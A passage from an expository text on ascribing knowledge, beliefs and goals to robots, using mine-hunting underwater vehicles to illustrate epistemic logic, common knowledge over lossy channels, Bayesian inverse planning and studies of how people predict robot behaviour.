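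The table also shows what each vehicle knows about the other. In state e, vehicle 2 knows that vehicle 1 knows about the mine, because vehicle 2 holds a 4 only in that state. But vehicle 1 doesn't know that vehicle 2 knows, because vehicle 1's map is also consistent with state c, in which the broadcast was lost. These results are useful to an engineer, but they don't support Horn and colleagues' claim that the vehicles treat one another as believers, because vehicle 2 "knows that vehicle 1 knows" while storing only a single number about an object on the seabed.

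The result depends on what the engineer counts as the local state. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) allows several choices, including a component's current memory and its complete history. Suppose both vehicles can inspect objects. If the local state is the 2006 Idaho map, a vehicle with a 4 on its map doesn't know whether the number came from its own sonar or from a neighbour's report. If the local state is everything the vehicle has ever observed, it does know, even if its program kept no record of the source.

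Rosenschein's approach was also a way to build robots. *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, part of the same survey as *Agents as Intentional Systems*, explains that a designer uses a logic of knowledge to specify what the agent should know, then compiles the specification into a digital circuit. The circuit handles no symbols and responds within a provable time limit. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, point out that such a machine can satisfy the standard logic of knowledge without storing any formulas. Finding no sentence about the mine inside the machine therefore wouldn't show that it didn't know about the mine.

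### Allowing for false beliefs

On this definition, a vehicle can't know something false, because the actual state is always among the states compatible with its local state. Beliefs can be false, so the engineer needs a weaker notion than knowledge to describe a vehicle that makes mistakes.

Real inspections can go wrong, so the table needs two more states. In g, the object is a rock, but vehicle 1 has misclassified it as a mine and vehicle 2 still holds a 2. In h, vehicle 2 has also received the wrong verdict. When vehicle 1 holds a 4, the state can now be c, e, g or h. The object is a rock in g and h, so vehicle 1 no longer knows that the object is a mine, even when it is one. In a model that includes every possible malfunction, the vehicles know very little about the seabed.

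The engineer can rank the states by plausibility and say that a vehicle believes whatever is true in the most plausible states that its local state allows. Suppose she ranks states without an inspection error above states with one. The most plausible states in which vehicle 1 holds a 4 are then c and e, so it believes that the object is a mine, which is false if the actual state is g.

Halpern and Moses use a similar restriction to explain when a component can safely act on beliefs that aren't strictly knowledge. The beliefs must be true throughout some restricted set of possible histories, and no component may ever observe anything that reveals that the actual history lies outside that set. States a to f pass this test because every number that either vehicle can hold in g or h also occurs somewhere in a to f. They would fail it if the vehicles could inspect the object twice and keep both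 verdicts. A vehicle holding one verdict of "mine" and one of "rock" would have evidence that an inspection had gone wrong, and the engineer would have to consider the less plausible states.

The ranking comes from the engineer, and it need not match the probabilities. Suppose that one object in a hundred is a mine, that inspections always recognise a mine, and that they mistake one rock in twenty for one. The chance that an object marked 4 is a mine is then

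$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.17$$

According to the ranking, the vehicle believes the object is a mine, although the object is probably a rock. The ranking may still describe the vehicle well if the vehicle treats everything marked 4 as a mine. But then the engineer has chosen the ranking to fit the vehicle's behaviour, so her definition isn't independent evidence of what the vehicle believes.

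### What a group knows

Halpern and Moses extend the definition to groups in several ways. A group has distributed knowledge of p if someone who had all its members' information would know p. In state c of the original six-state table, vehicle 1 has found a mine and vehicle 2 hasn't heard, but neither vehicle knows that both these things are true. Vehicle 1 can't rule out e, in which vehicle 2 has heard, and vehicle 2 can't rule out a, b or d. Only c fits both vehicles' numbers, so the fleet has distributed knowledge that both are true. An engineer who recovers the vehicles and compares their maps can work this out.

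Unlike the majority judgments of a fleet that votes, pooled knowledge can't be inconsistent, because everything in it is true.

Common knowledge is much more demanding. Write E p for "everyone in the group knows p". Then p is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end:

$$C\,p = E\,p \wedge E\,E\,p \wedge E\,E\,E\,p \wedge \cdots$$

Halpern and Moses show why the extra levels matter with a puzzle in which two children, Alice and Bob, have muddy foreheads and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew. He then asks repeatedly whether either can prove their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time. Alice reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have said yes, so the second time she says yes, as does Bob. Without the announcement,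 neither could have worked it out, because Alice would not have known that Bob knew there was any mud. It would not have helped if their father had told each child privately.

The table gives a way to test for common knowledge. In state e, both vehicles know that the object is a mine. But vehicle 1 can't rule out c, and in c vehicle 2 can't rule out d, where the object is a rock. Two steps therefore lead from e to a state where the object isn't a mine, so it isn't common knowledge in e that the object is a mine. In general, p is common knowledge in a state only if p is true in every state reachable by any number of such steps.

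### Why acknowledgements never finish the job

The obvious remedy is for vehicle 2 to acknowledge the report. Then vehicle 1 knows that vehicle 2 knows, but vehicle 2 doesn't know whether its acknowledgement arrived, so vehicle 1 has to acknowledge that, and so on. If each message arrives with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chances fall quickly:

| Latest message to arrive | What this adds | Chance of getting this far |
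|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1's report | 2 knows there is a mine | 0.80 |
| Vehicle 2's acknowledgement | 1 knows that 2 knows | 0.64 |
| Vehicle 1's reply to that | 2 knows that 1 knows that 2 knows | 0.51 |
| Vehicle 2's reply to that | 1 knows that 2 knows that 1 knows that 2 knows | 0.41 |

Halpern and Moses prove that the vehicles can't reach common knowledge this way even if every message happens to arrive, so the shrinking probabilities aren't the real difficulty.

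They adapt an old puzzle in which two generals can win only by attacking together, but their messenger may be captured. In the new version, two vehicles must tow a mine away together, and either one will set it off if it starts alone. The vehicles will not start unless a message gets through. Suppose some protocol lets them start and guarantees that neither starts alone. Take the case in which they start after the fewest delivered messages.

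1. At least one message must have arrived, since they don't start without one.
2. The sender of the last message to arrive starts without knowing whether it arrived, because nothing came back afterwards. The sender would therefore have started even if that message had gone missing.
3. Neither vehicle ever starts alone, so the other vehicle would have started too, without having received the last message.
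4. So they would have started after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of the fewest.

No such protocol exists, except one under which the vehicles never start at all.

The general theorem covers any fact, not just a plan to start towing. Nothing becomes common knowledge over an unreliable channel unless it would have become common knowledge without any messages. When a fact is common knowledge, every member of the group knows that it is, so any one member's local history determines whether the fact is common knowledge. If the last message to arrive had been lost instead, its sender's history would be the same, and so the same facts would be common knowledge. Removing the messages one at a time in this way leads to a history in which none arrived and the same facts are still common knowledge.

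Despite the theorem, vehicles can still coordinate using clocks and advance planning. If all the vehicles have perfectly synchronised clocks, then at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Vehicles that leave the ship with an order to start towing at five can do so together without exchanging messages. But they can't make a new plan common knowledge by sending messages about it.

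### What cooperation can rely on instead

Most cooperation needs much less than common knowledge. For example, a vehicle that repeats a report until another vehicle receives it needs to know only that the other vehicle knows the report's contents, and one acknowledgement is enough for that.

Vehicles that must act together can also accept a small risk. Halpern and Moses note that a protocol can make it very likely that if one party acts, the other will too. Suppose vehicle 1 sends the order to start towing five times and then starts at the agreed time regardless, while vehicle 2 starts if it has received the order at least once. Vehicle 2 never starts alone. Vehicle 1 starts alone only if all five messages fail, which has probability

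$$0.2^5 = 0.00032$$

or about 1 in 3,000. Repeating the order thus does far more for coordination than a chain of acknowledgements. The figure does assume that the failures are independent. If a passing ship's engine drowns out the channel for a minute, all five may fail together.

Halpern and Moses also define weaker forms of common knowledge, in which everyone comes to know a fact within a fixed interval of one another, or eventually. These help when messages always arrive but take an uncertain time. On a channel that loses messages, they are no easier to create than common knowledge. On such a channel, no protocol in which a vehicle ever starts towing can guarantee even that the other will eventually start too.

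Uncertain timing alone is enough to prevent ordinary common knowledge. If a message may arrive at once or a second later, and the recipient can't tell which, each further level of "he knows that she knows" takes another second, so the full sequence never finishes. Strictly speaking, then, people who shake hands on a deal don't have common knowledge of it either. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, treat this as a flaw in the definition. They tie each person's knowledge to an event instead of a shared moment. When the sender sends the message, she knows that the recipient will know, when he receives it, that she knew when she sent it, and so on. Even a letter sent by carrier pigeon then creates common knowledge, if pigeons always arrive. The underwater channel still doesn't qualify, because the new definition requires that if either event happens, the other does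 too, and a vehicle can send a message that nobody receives.

Vehicles can achieve a shared belief, which may be false, more easily than common knowledge. If vehicle 1 treats message loss as implausible, then soon after sending a report it will believe that the report is common knowledge. With one message in five lost, it will often be wrong. Halpern and Moses discuss a milder case, in which the message is certain to arrive and the sender's belief is false only until then. They compare this to a database whose sites record a transaction at slightly different times and briefly disagree. Levesque and colleagues require mutual belief rather than common knowledge for a joint goal, so two vehicles could satisfy their definition over a lossy channel. But a vehicle that believes it shares a joint goal could be mistaken, and an engineer would have to examine both vehicles to find out.

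### Testing the definition

The definition attributes too much knowledge to the vehicle. If p is true in every state that the vehicle's local state allows, then so is everything that follows logically from p, and the vehicle knows all of it. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. For example, a vehicle that stores a 600-digit product of two primes "knows" the factors, because they are the same in every possible state, although nobody has a practical way to compute them. Even a component that is always in the same state, and so can't register anything, knows every fact that is true in all possible states of the system.

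In *The Logical Omniscience of Reactive Systems*, Seel (1991) argues that the problem comes from treating features of the logic as claims about how an agent reasons. Such claims would be absurd for an agent that derives one formula from another, since real agents run out of time. But some reactive systems respond to their inputs by fast mechanisms without deriving formulas, and an observer can still formally describe what such a system knows in each state. Here, "it knows p" describes the information in the system's state, and that information includes its logical consequences. This use of "knows" is consistent, but an engineer usually means something else when she says that the vehicle believes something and will act on it. McCarthy's standards are closer to ordinary usage because he requires a machine to believe only the obvious consequences of its beliefs.

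The two approaches also differ on self-knowledge. McCarthy's thermostat has no belief that it believes the room is too hot. On the possible-states definition, a thermostat that knows the room is too hot also knows that it knows this, because it has that knowledge in every state that its local state allows. When it doesn't know something, it knows that too. Proving that a vehicle has this sort of self-knowledge therefore wouldn't support Horn and colleagues' claims about the vehicles' self-awareness, since the same proof works for a thermostat.

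A machine may also be unable to use what it knows. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi call their notion of knowledge "external" because a designer uses it to reason about the system, and a component can't use it to answer questions. Suppose a vehicle logs a magnetic reading that occurs only near mines, but no part of its program ever reads the log. If its local state includes the log, the vehicle knows a mine is nearby but may still swim into it. The engineer can avoid this result by including in the local state only the data that the control program reads. Using complete histories as local states is better for proving that a task is impossible, as Halpern and Moses do, because a component that can't do something with all the information it has ever received can't do it with less.

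Most importantly, the ascription is only as accurate as the model's list of possible states. Adding states g and h to the table removed vehicle 1's knowledge, though the vehicle itself didn't change. Likewise, an engineer who leaves out states in which silt hides a mine may prove that a vehicle knows a cell is clear when it doesn't. Rechecking the proof, by hand or with a program that searches every listed state, won't expose the omission, because the proof is correct for those states.

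Some of the assumptions are easy to overlook, as Fagin and colleagues show with an example that also applies to the vehicles. Suppose vehicle 1 doesn't know whether some fact about the seabed is true. It does know that if the fact is true, vehicle 2 knows it, and that if the fact is false, vehicle 2 doesn't know that it is false. This situation seems impossible if the vehicles never forget anything and can always talk. If the fact were false, vehicle 2 could report that it didn't know the fact to be true, and vehicle 1 would deduce that it was false. The two would then have discovered something about the seabed just by talking, when neither had any evidence of it. So the fact must be true whenever vehicle 1 is in this position, which means vehicle 1 knows it after all.

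Now suppose the fact is that the channel between the vehicles is working. Vehicle 1 has sent a message over the working channel but has had no reply. Vehicle 2 has received the message, so it knows that the channel works. If the channel had been down, vehicle 2 would not have known, because it could not have ruled out that vehicle 1 had nothing to send. Vehicle 1 can work all this out and still not know which case it is in, so the "impossible" situation is an ordinary one. The argument against it assumed that vehicle 2 could always report its ignorance, but it cannot do so when the channel is down.

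## Inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour

An engineer who can't list every state a vehicle might be in can still infer its beliefs from what it does. If it turns away from an object, she might infer that it believes another vehicle has inspected the object, because that belief would make the action sensible. Cognitive scientists have turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation called inverse planning, which takes an agent's actions and works out which beliefs and goals would have led a planner to choose them.

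The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{belief, goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{belief, goal}) \times P(\text{belief, goal})$$

The last term is the prior, which is how probable that combination of belief and goal was before the vehicle acted. The term before it is the likelihood, which is how probable the actions would be if the vehicle had that belief and goal. The observer multiplies the two for every combination she is considering, then divides each product by their total so that the results, called posteriors, add up to 1. Belief and goal appear together in the formula because, as Dennett noted in 1971, an observer can infer one only by assuming something about the other.

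### A skipped object

Suppose a swimmer has reported an unknown object, and another vehicle passes close to it without stopping. The engineer thinks of three explanations. The vehicle may believe that the object has already had its inspection, it may believe that the cell is dangerous, or it may simply prefer to keep its place in the formation. She gives each a prior and estimates how likely it would make the skip:

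| Explanation | Prior | Chance of skipping | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the object inspected | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Believes the cell dangerous | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Prefers to keep formation | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The products add up to 0.81, and dividing each by 0.81 gives the last column. The skip counts slightly against the third explanation but doesn't help distinguish the two beliefs. The first was two and a half times as probable as the second before the skip and still is, because the skip is equally likely under both. More watching won't help much. If the vehicle kept passing the object, and each pass were independent evidence, the probability of the third explanation would approach zero, but that of the first could never rise above 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.71.

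So the engineer intervenes. She tells the vehicle that nobody has inspected the object, and it turns round and goes back:

| Explanation | Before the message | Chance of returning | Product | After the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the object inspected | 0.56 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Believed the cell dangerous | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Preferred to keep formation | 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

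One message helped the engineer distinguish between the explanations, which no number of passes could have done, because it put the vehicle in a situation where they predict different behaviour. The engineer would also have learned a lot if the vehicle had carried on, since the probability of the first explanation would have dropped to 0.13, with the other two at 0.46 and 0.41.

The message has to change what the vehicle believes without ordering it to return. In the six-slot language, the closest option would be to repeat the report "Unknown Object" with the cell. If the leader instead sent the request "Inspect Unknown Object", a vehicle that always obeys the leader would go back whichever explanation was true, so its return wouldn't change the posteriors.

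The figure of 0.88 also depends on the engineer having thought of the right explanations. A vehicle that never received the swimmer's report would probably have passed the object too, and it would also have gone back when told about it. That explanation isn't in the table, so the calculation gives it no probability. Even if the engineer added it, this test couldn't distinguish it from the first explanation. The engineer would need other evidence, such as the vehicle's log of received messages.

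### Where the likelihoods come from

The likelihoods above are guesses. In a full inverse-planning model they come from a model of how the agent plans, which *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) sets out one step at a time. The agent has a goal, and the world starts in some state. At each step the agent observes part of the world, updates its belief, and chooses an action, which changes the world. The chance that it chooses action a, given belief b and goal g, is

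$$P(a \mid b, g) = \frac{e^{-\beta Q_g(b,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta Q_g(b,a')}}$$

Here Q is the estimated cost of reaching the goal from the state the agent believes the world is in, if it takes that action first and then follows the best plan. The number β describes how reliably the agent picks actions with a lower Q.

The vehicle can skip or return. If β = 1 and returning costs 2.2 units more than skipping for a vehicle that believes the object has been inspected, the formula gives a 0.90 chance of skipping. For a vehicle that prefers to keep formation but has some interest in the object, a difference of only 0.4 units gives a 0.60 chance of skipping.

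The choice of β affects how much the engineer can conclude. With β = 0, the vehicle acts at random, so the skip has a probability of 0.5 under every explanation and the posteriors equal the priors. With a very large β, the vehicle almost always takes the best action given its beliefs and goals. A single odd movement, such as drifting toward the object in a current, could then lead the engineer to rule out the true explanation. Dennett starts from perfect rationality and revises it case by case, whereas inverse planning uses a number that an engineer could estimate from earlier missions.

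For a longer track, the observer takes each history of the world that fits what she saw, multiplies the probabilities of its steps, and adds up the products. The number of histories grows quickly with the length of the track, so researchers have put much of their effort into approximations.

### How closely the calculation matches human judgement

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed the method as an account of how people understand one another's actions. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) tested a version that infers beliefs and desires together.

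In one example, a hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) share two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People watching this tend to conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck was probably behind the building. A rule such as "he wants whatever he walks to" can't produce this answer, because the Mexican truck isn't there.

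Sixteen participants watched animations of such walks and rated how much the student wanted each truck and what he had first believed about the far spot. In a second experiment, the participants couldn't see the food carts. They knew which carts the student preferred and had to work out from his path where each cart was. Carts could also be closed, so there were 24 possible arrangements.

Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with their model and with three simpler ones. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would be no relation:

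| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes the student's beliefs are always true | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Ignores the effort of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Uses only cues from his movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model did best overall, but on beliefs the model based on movement cues did just as well. This matters if people's judgements are to be used as evidence about a robot's beliefs, because people may sometimes reach them by a shortcut such as "he went that way, so he thought it was there". However, the researchers had to fit the cue-based model separately to each experiment, with ten adjustable weights in the first and 48 in the second, and it still did much worse than the full model on desires and on the locations of the carts. Its predictions about beliefs also fell into two clumps, while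 the participants' ratings were more finely graded.

High correlations also don't show that the participants were right. The student was a triangle moving around a screen, with no beliefs for the ratings to match. The results suggest that an engineer's everyday guesses about a vehicle resemble inverse planning, but those guesses could still be wrong. The researchers also left out five of their 78 scenarios from the first experiment because the student's behaviour in them made no sense for a rational agent. An engineer can't leave out a vehicle's strangest behaviour, because that is often what she most needs to explain.

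The cart experiment suggests that an observer who knows a vehicle's goal can learn about the seabed from its path, just as the participants learned where the carts were. A vehicle that keeps turning away from a place may have detected something there that the observer can't see.

### An earlier method without probabilities

In *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling* (1994), Brafman and Tennenholtz first presented a way to ascribe beliefs to an agent based on its choices. They wanted to make precise McCarthy's idea that one can ascribe beliefs to a machine that contains nothing resembling a belief.

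In *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model*, Brafman and Tennenholtz give the example of a robot looking for a small can, which is at one of three places, A, B or C. The robot can recognise the can from two metres away. Finding it is worth 30 points, less one for every metre travelled. A is about 11 metres from the start and B about 4 metres beyond that, so a robot that tries A first and then B scores 19 if the can is at A and 15 if it is at B.

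In this method, a belief is the set of places where the robot thinks the can could plausibly be. The observer must also assume a rule that the robot uses to choose between plans when it isn't sure where the can is. One such rule is maximin, which selects the plan whose worst result is best. The observer then looks for a belief that would make the robot's actual path the best one available under that rule.

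Suppose the robot sets off up the left-hand side without heading straight for any one place. If it considered only one place plausible, it would go directly there. If it considered B and C plausible, it would keep further to the right, and if it considered all three plausible, it would go up the middle. Brafman and Tennenholtz conclude that it believes the can is at A or B. They can then predict that it will continue in the same direction until it can see which place has the can. If it sees the can at B, they revise the ascribed belief to B alone and predict a turn to the right.

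This method needs no priors, which are often the hardest part of inverse planning to justify, but it assumes that the robot always does what is best given its beliefs and goal. If a gust of wind pushed the robot to the left, the observer would ascribe the wrong belief or find that no belief fits the path, whereas in inverse planning a small deviation is only weak evidence. The observer also has to know the robot's goal and its rule for choosing. In the example, the observer ascribes the same belief whether the robot uses the maximin rule or maximises the average score, but in other cases the two rules may lead to different beliefs.

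Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997), in *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers*, asked when the method gives an answer. They describe a class of "goal-seeking" agents for which some combination of beliefs, preferences and choice rule always fits the behaviour. Several combinations may fit the same behaviour, so they also propose two criteria for choosing among them and show conditions under which only one remains.

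### Inverse planning since 2017

For most of its history, inverse planning required a researcher to write down the possible beliefs, goals and actions by hand. *AutoToM* (2025) instead uses a large language model to propose the relevant mental states for a given story, suggest hypotheses about them and estimate the likelihoods. ("ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want.) The system answered questions in a range of settings better than the alternatives its developers tried, but it sometimes suggests irrelevant hypotheses, overlooks a mental state that matters, or misjudges likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar.

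Robots can also use language models to apply the method to people. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot see a construction from different sides, and the robot doesn't know what the person is trying to build. For each possible target, a language model predicts what the person would do, and the system compares the prediction with what the person has done so far. This is the same method as the engineer's table of explanations, with a language model supplying the column of likelihoods.

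To test whether such inferences are accurate, researchers need to know what the agent actually believes. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) uses a simulated person, whose beliefs are known, who walks around a household while a robot watches and infers where the person believes things are. The robot's errors about the person's beliefs were substantially smaller than the person's own errors about the household, so the robot wasn't simply assuming that the person knew everything. But the simulated person had perfect perception and identified objects exactly as the robot did. This removed a major source of error, since a real observer often doesn't know what another agent can perceive.

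*Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that learns to infer agents' beliefs without examples labelled with the correct belief. When its developers altered the inferred beliefs, the system's predictions of the agents' actions changed systematically. This shows that the system uses the inferred beliefs to make predictions, but not that the agents have those beliefs.

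Work on groups has had to consider relationships as well as beliefs and goals. If Alice and Bob share several dishes at a restaurant, a standard model infers that each wanted to try several dishes and that sharing was efficient. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* also treats the relationship between two people as a constraint on what they do together, much as a wall constrains where they can walk. The 2026 paper is about people, but the same approach could help with vehicles. A follower may stay near the leader because of its role, and an engineer whose model omits roles may wrongly attribute its movements to a belief.

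An engineer may not see a robot's behaviour at all, which is usual underwater. *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, by Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, models how people infer mental states from traces, as when someone finds an open door and concludes that the last person left in a hurry. Similarly, an engineer who recovers a vehicle's map and battery record has to reconstruct what the vehicle did before she can ask why.

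An observer may find it hard to know which beliefs and goals to consider for an unfamiliar agent. Persiani and Hellström start from models of agents that the observer already understands, and look for a combination that would make the new agent's behaviour rational. Stacy, Gabaldon and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance*, look for analogies instead. Their system might store examples of strangers approaching customers at a petrol station to ask for directions, and of a customer running from a burning car. If a customer then runs from a stranger, the system can combine these examples and suggest that he felt threatened. They acknowledge that an agent may not know the reasons that the system attributes to it, especially if it learned the behaviour by trial and error.

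### Predicting a robot without ascribing beliefs

An observer can predict behaviour that seems to depend on a false belief without itself representing beliefs. In *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, a small robot always drives toward the nearest green circle it can see. If a red box hides the nearest circle, the robot heads for another one. A second system, trained on 600 pairs of images expanded to 6,000, learned to produce a picture of where the robot would go. To get the picture right, it had to account for what the box hid from the robot, so the researchers call this a false-belief test.

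However, the robot's program contains one rule about visible circles, and the observing system only has to learn how boxes and circles in one image relate to a path in another. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) repeats a warning that deep-learning systems may solve theory-of-mind tasks through such shortcuts. The experiment shows that a machine can learn to predict what another will do when its view is blocked. It is weaker evidence that the observing machine ascribes beliefs, and it gives no reason to think that the observed robot has any.

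*Mind or Message?* (2026) asked simulated agents what their conversation partners believed about them. Their answers matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. The paper's explanation is that both agents drew on their shared conversation and neither kept an independent model of the other's private state. An agent can therefore often identify its partner's beliefs by tracking what each of them has said.

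### Telling what a robot has perceived

To guess what a robot believes, a person usually has to guess what it has perceived, and its senses may be nothing like a human's. Thellman and Ziemke (2021), in *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, argue that this makes robots particularly hard to explain. For example, someone who sees an underwater vehicle pass directly over an object may assume that the vehicle detected it, but side-scan sonar covers the areas to either side and usually leaves a blind strip directly underneath.

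In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) studied the problem with 155 participants in four experiments. Participants watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, facing two baskets. Someone put a ball in one basket, drew a curtain in front of the robot and quietly moved the ball to the other basket. The robot then had to point to the ball. An eye tracker recorded whether the participant glanced at one of the robot's arms before it moved. A glance at the arm nearer the original basket suggested that the participant expected the robot to be mistaken.

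In the first experiment, thirty people saw an opaque curtain and thirty others saw a transparent one. With the opaque curtain, 11 of the 13 people who glanced at an arm expected the robot to point mistakenly to the original basket. With the transparent curtain, four of the ten who glanced at an arm expected this mistake. People seem to have assumed that the robot couldn't see through the opaque curtain, and to have been unsure whether it could see through the transparent one. Thellman and Ziemke acknowledge that ten glances are too few to rule out a modest preference either way.

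The second experiment used baskets that made distinctive sounds, so a person behind the opaque curtain could have heard the ball move. All eight recorded glances went to the same arm. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that the participants expected the robot to locate the ball by listening. But they report that the glances went to the left arm, which in their description of the design was the arm for a robot that had not heard the move. One of the two statements must be wrong, and the conclusion depends on which.

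The third experiment tested whether people can learn what a robot perceives by watching it. The robot now behaved contrary to expectation, finding the ball despite the opaque curtain or failing to find it despite the transparent one. Over five trials, the share of correct predictions went from 26% to 64%, 73%, 75% and 69%. Most of the improvement came by the second trial, when participants had seen the robot point only once.

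In the fourth experiment, one group read a sentence about what the robot could or couldn't perceive before watching each video, and another group didn't. The first group predicted correctly in 24 of 38 cases (63%), and the second in 16 of 36 (44%). The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Thellman and Ziemke suggest that verbal information may be of limited value. The evidence for that is thin, because if the cases are treated as independent, the result is compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to an improvement of about 40 percentage points. The information did significantly help in the trial with the opaque curtain.

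All of these figures come from the roughly 38% of trials in which a participant glanced at an arm in time. The robot in the videos couldn't see, so the experiments measure what people assume about a robot. They show that people would often be wrong about a robot whose senses differ from theirs, but can correct their assumptions quickly when they see what it does. An engineer who has run many missions with the same vehicles should therefore be a better judge of what a vehicle has perceived than a visitor to the ship.

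### Whether belief talk improves predictions

None of this shows that ascribing beliefs to a robot improves predictions, as Dennett's test requires. Thellman and Ziemke (2019) found in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* that researchers had mostly studied other questions, such as whether people ascribe mental states to robots and which ones. They wrote that whether the ascriptions help people predict what robots do "remains largely unassessed".

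False-belief tasks have been recommended for testing whether people take the intentional stance toward a robot, because an observer who ascribes beliefs to the robot and one who just looks at the facts will make different predictions only when the robot is mistaken. A wrong prediction doesn't show that an observer has abandoned the intentional stance, however, since she may have ascribed the wrong belief.

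Their later experiments with the curtain used a task of this kind, but did not compare belief talk with an alternative. In the learning experiment, the robot behind the opaque curtain always pointed to the basket with the ball, and the one behind the transparent curtain always pointed to the other basket. A participant could have learned either rule without thinking about the robot's beliefs. A researcher could test whether belief talk is useful by giving one group such a rule and another group a description of the robot's senses, then changing the situation so that the rule no longer applies.

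Questionnaires are a more common way to study the intentional stance toward robots. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) showed people pictures of a humanoid robot and asked them to choose between a mentalistic and a mechanistic explanation of what it was doing. People chose mechanistic explanations more often, but they also chose a good number of mentalistic ones. This is evidence about how people prefer to describe a robot, but it doesn't show whether either description would help them predict its behaviour.

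Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, argues that such questionnaires cover only half of the intentional stance. They measure whether people ascribe beliefs and desires to a robot, but not whether people expect it to act rationally on them. Someone might think that an approaching driverless car wants to avoid hurting her but sometimes behaves irrationally. She would choose the mentalistic description on a questionnaire and still step back from the kerb. A researcher can't tell what people expect a robot to do without knowing how rational they think it is.

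Datteri also points out that Dennett deliberately left rationality undefined, so the intentional stance alone doesn't yield precise predictions. Inverse planning defines rationality through its costs and β. A researcher could use it to measure what the questionnaires leave out, by asking people to predict a robot's choices and finding the value of β that best fits their answers. A low value would show that they expect the robot to act erratically, whatever beliefs they ascribe to it.

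### Whether people think the beliefs are real

People who ascribe beliefs to a robot don't necessarily think it has a mind. Thellman and Ziemke compare this to watching Donald Duck chase the chipmunks who are stealing his popcorn. Viewers explain the chase by his anger, although they know he is a drawing. Someone may likewise say what a robot wants and then, when a researcher asks, deny that it has a mind. The wording of the question also matters. In one study that Thellman and Ziemke describe, people could say either that a robot "knew" where a box was or that it "identified" the location, and they tended to prefer "identified".

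Thellman and Ziemke know of no evidence that people predict a robot's behaviour any better or worse when they think its beliefs are real. This fits Dennett's view that the predictions are the same either way. But few researchers have looked for such evidence, so its absence is only weak support for his view.

It is also debatable whether anyone can ascribe a belief while staying neutral about whether it is real. If ascribing a belief to a vehicle means judging that the vehicle has it, then the person ascribing it isn't neutral. She can stay neutral only if she is doing something else, such as playing along with a story or adopting an assumption to see where it leads. An engineer who says that a vehicle "thinks" an object is a rock may be doing any of these, and researchers can't tell which from a questionnaire that records only her words. They would have to ask her separately what she thinks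 is going on inside the vehicle.

### Explaining an underwater vehicle to its operators

Operators of underwater vehicles can rarely watch them closely, so they depend on what the software reports. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018) at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh studied how a system should explain a vehicle's behaviour to operators. They had an expert talk through the reasons for what a vehicle does, turned this into a model of its behaviour, and used the model to generate explanations in ordinary language. In an online study with operators, the best explanations gave several possible reasons but worded each briefly.

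That result suits cases like the skipped object. A system that reported only the most probable explanation would hide a 44% chance that the reason was something else. An operator who sees all three explanations can work out what she would need to ask the vehicle, or tell it, in order to decide between them.

More recent work on explanation between people and robots also considers what each believes about the other's beliefs. In *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025), the robot models what the person believes in order to correct false beliefs while they work together. *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?* (Thellman, Koenders and colleagues, 2024) examines what people think a robot believes about their intentions. For example, an operator who wrongly assumes that a vehicle knows she has changed the plan may wait for it to act on the change instead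 of telling it.

The explanations in the Heriot-Watt study came from the expert's account of the vehicle. An expert who didn't know about a rule in the program would leave it out, and the operators would receive clear explanations that omitted the real reason for the vehicle's behaviour. Finding the omission would require comparing the explanations with the vehicle's program and records.

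## What behaviour cannot settle

If rival explanations predict the same behaviour, as two did for the skipped object, an engineer can't tell which is right by watching the vehicle for longer. This is an identifiability problem, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind could not single out one explanation. Several theorems address when this happens with beliefs and goals. Some of the results are discouraging and others surprisingly encouraging, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about what the observer already knows.

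### Two explanations for the same choices

Suppose a vehicle decides after each sonar pass over a cell whether to scan the cell again. Each pass has a known chance of detecting a mine if there is one. The engineer considers two explanations of its decisions:

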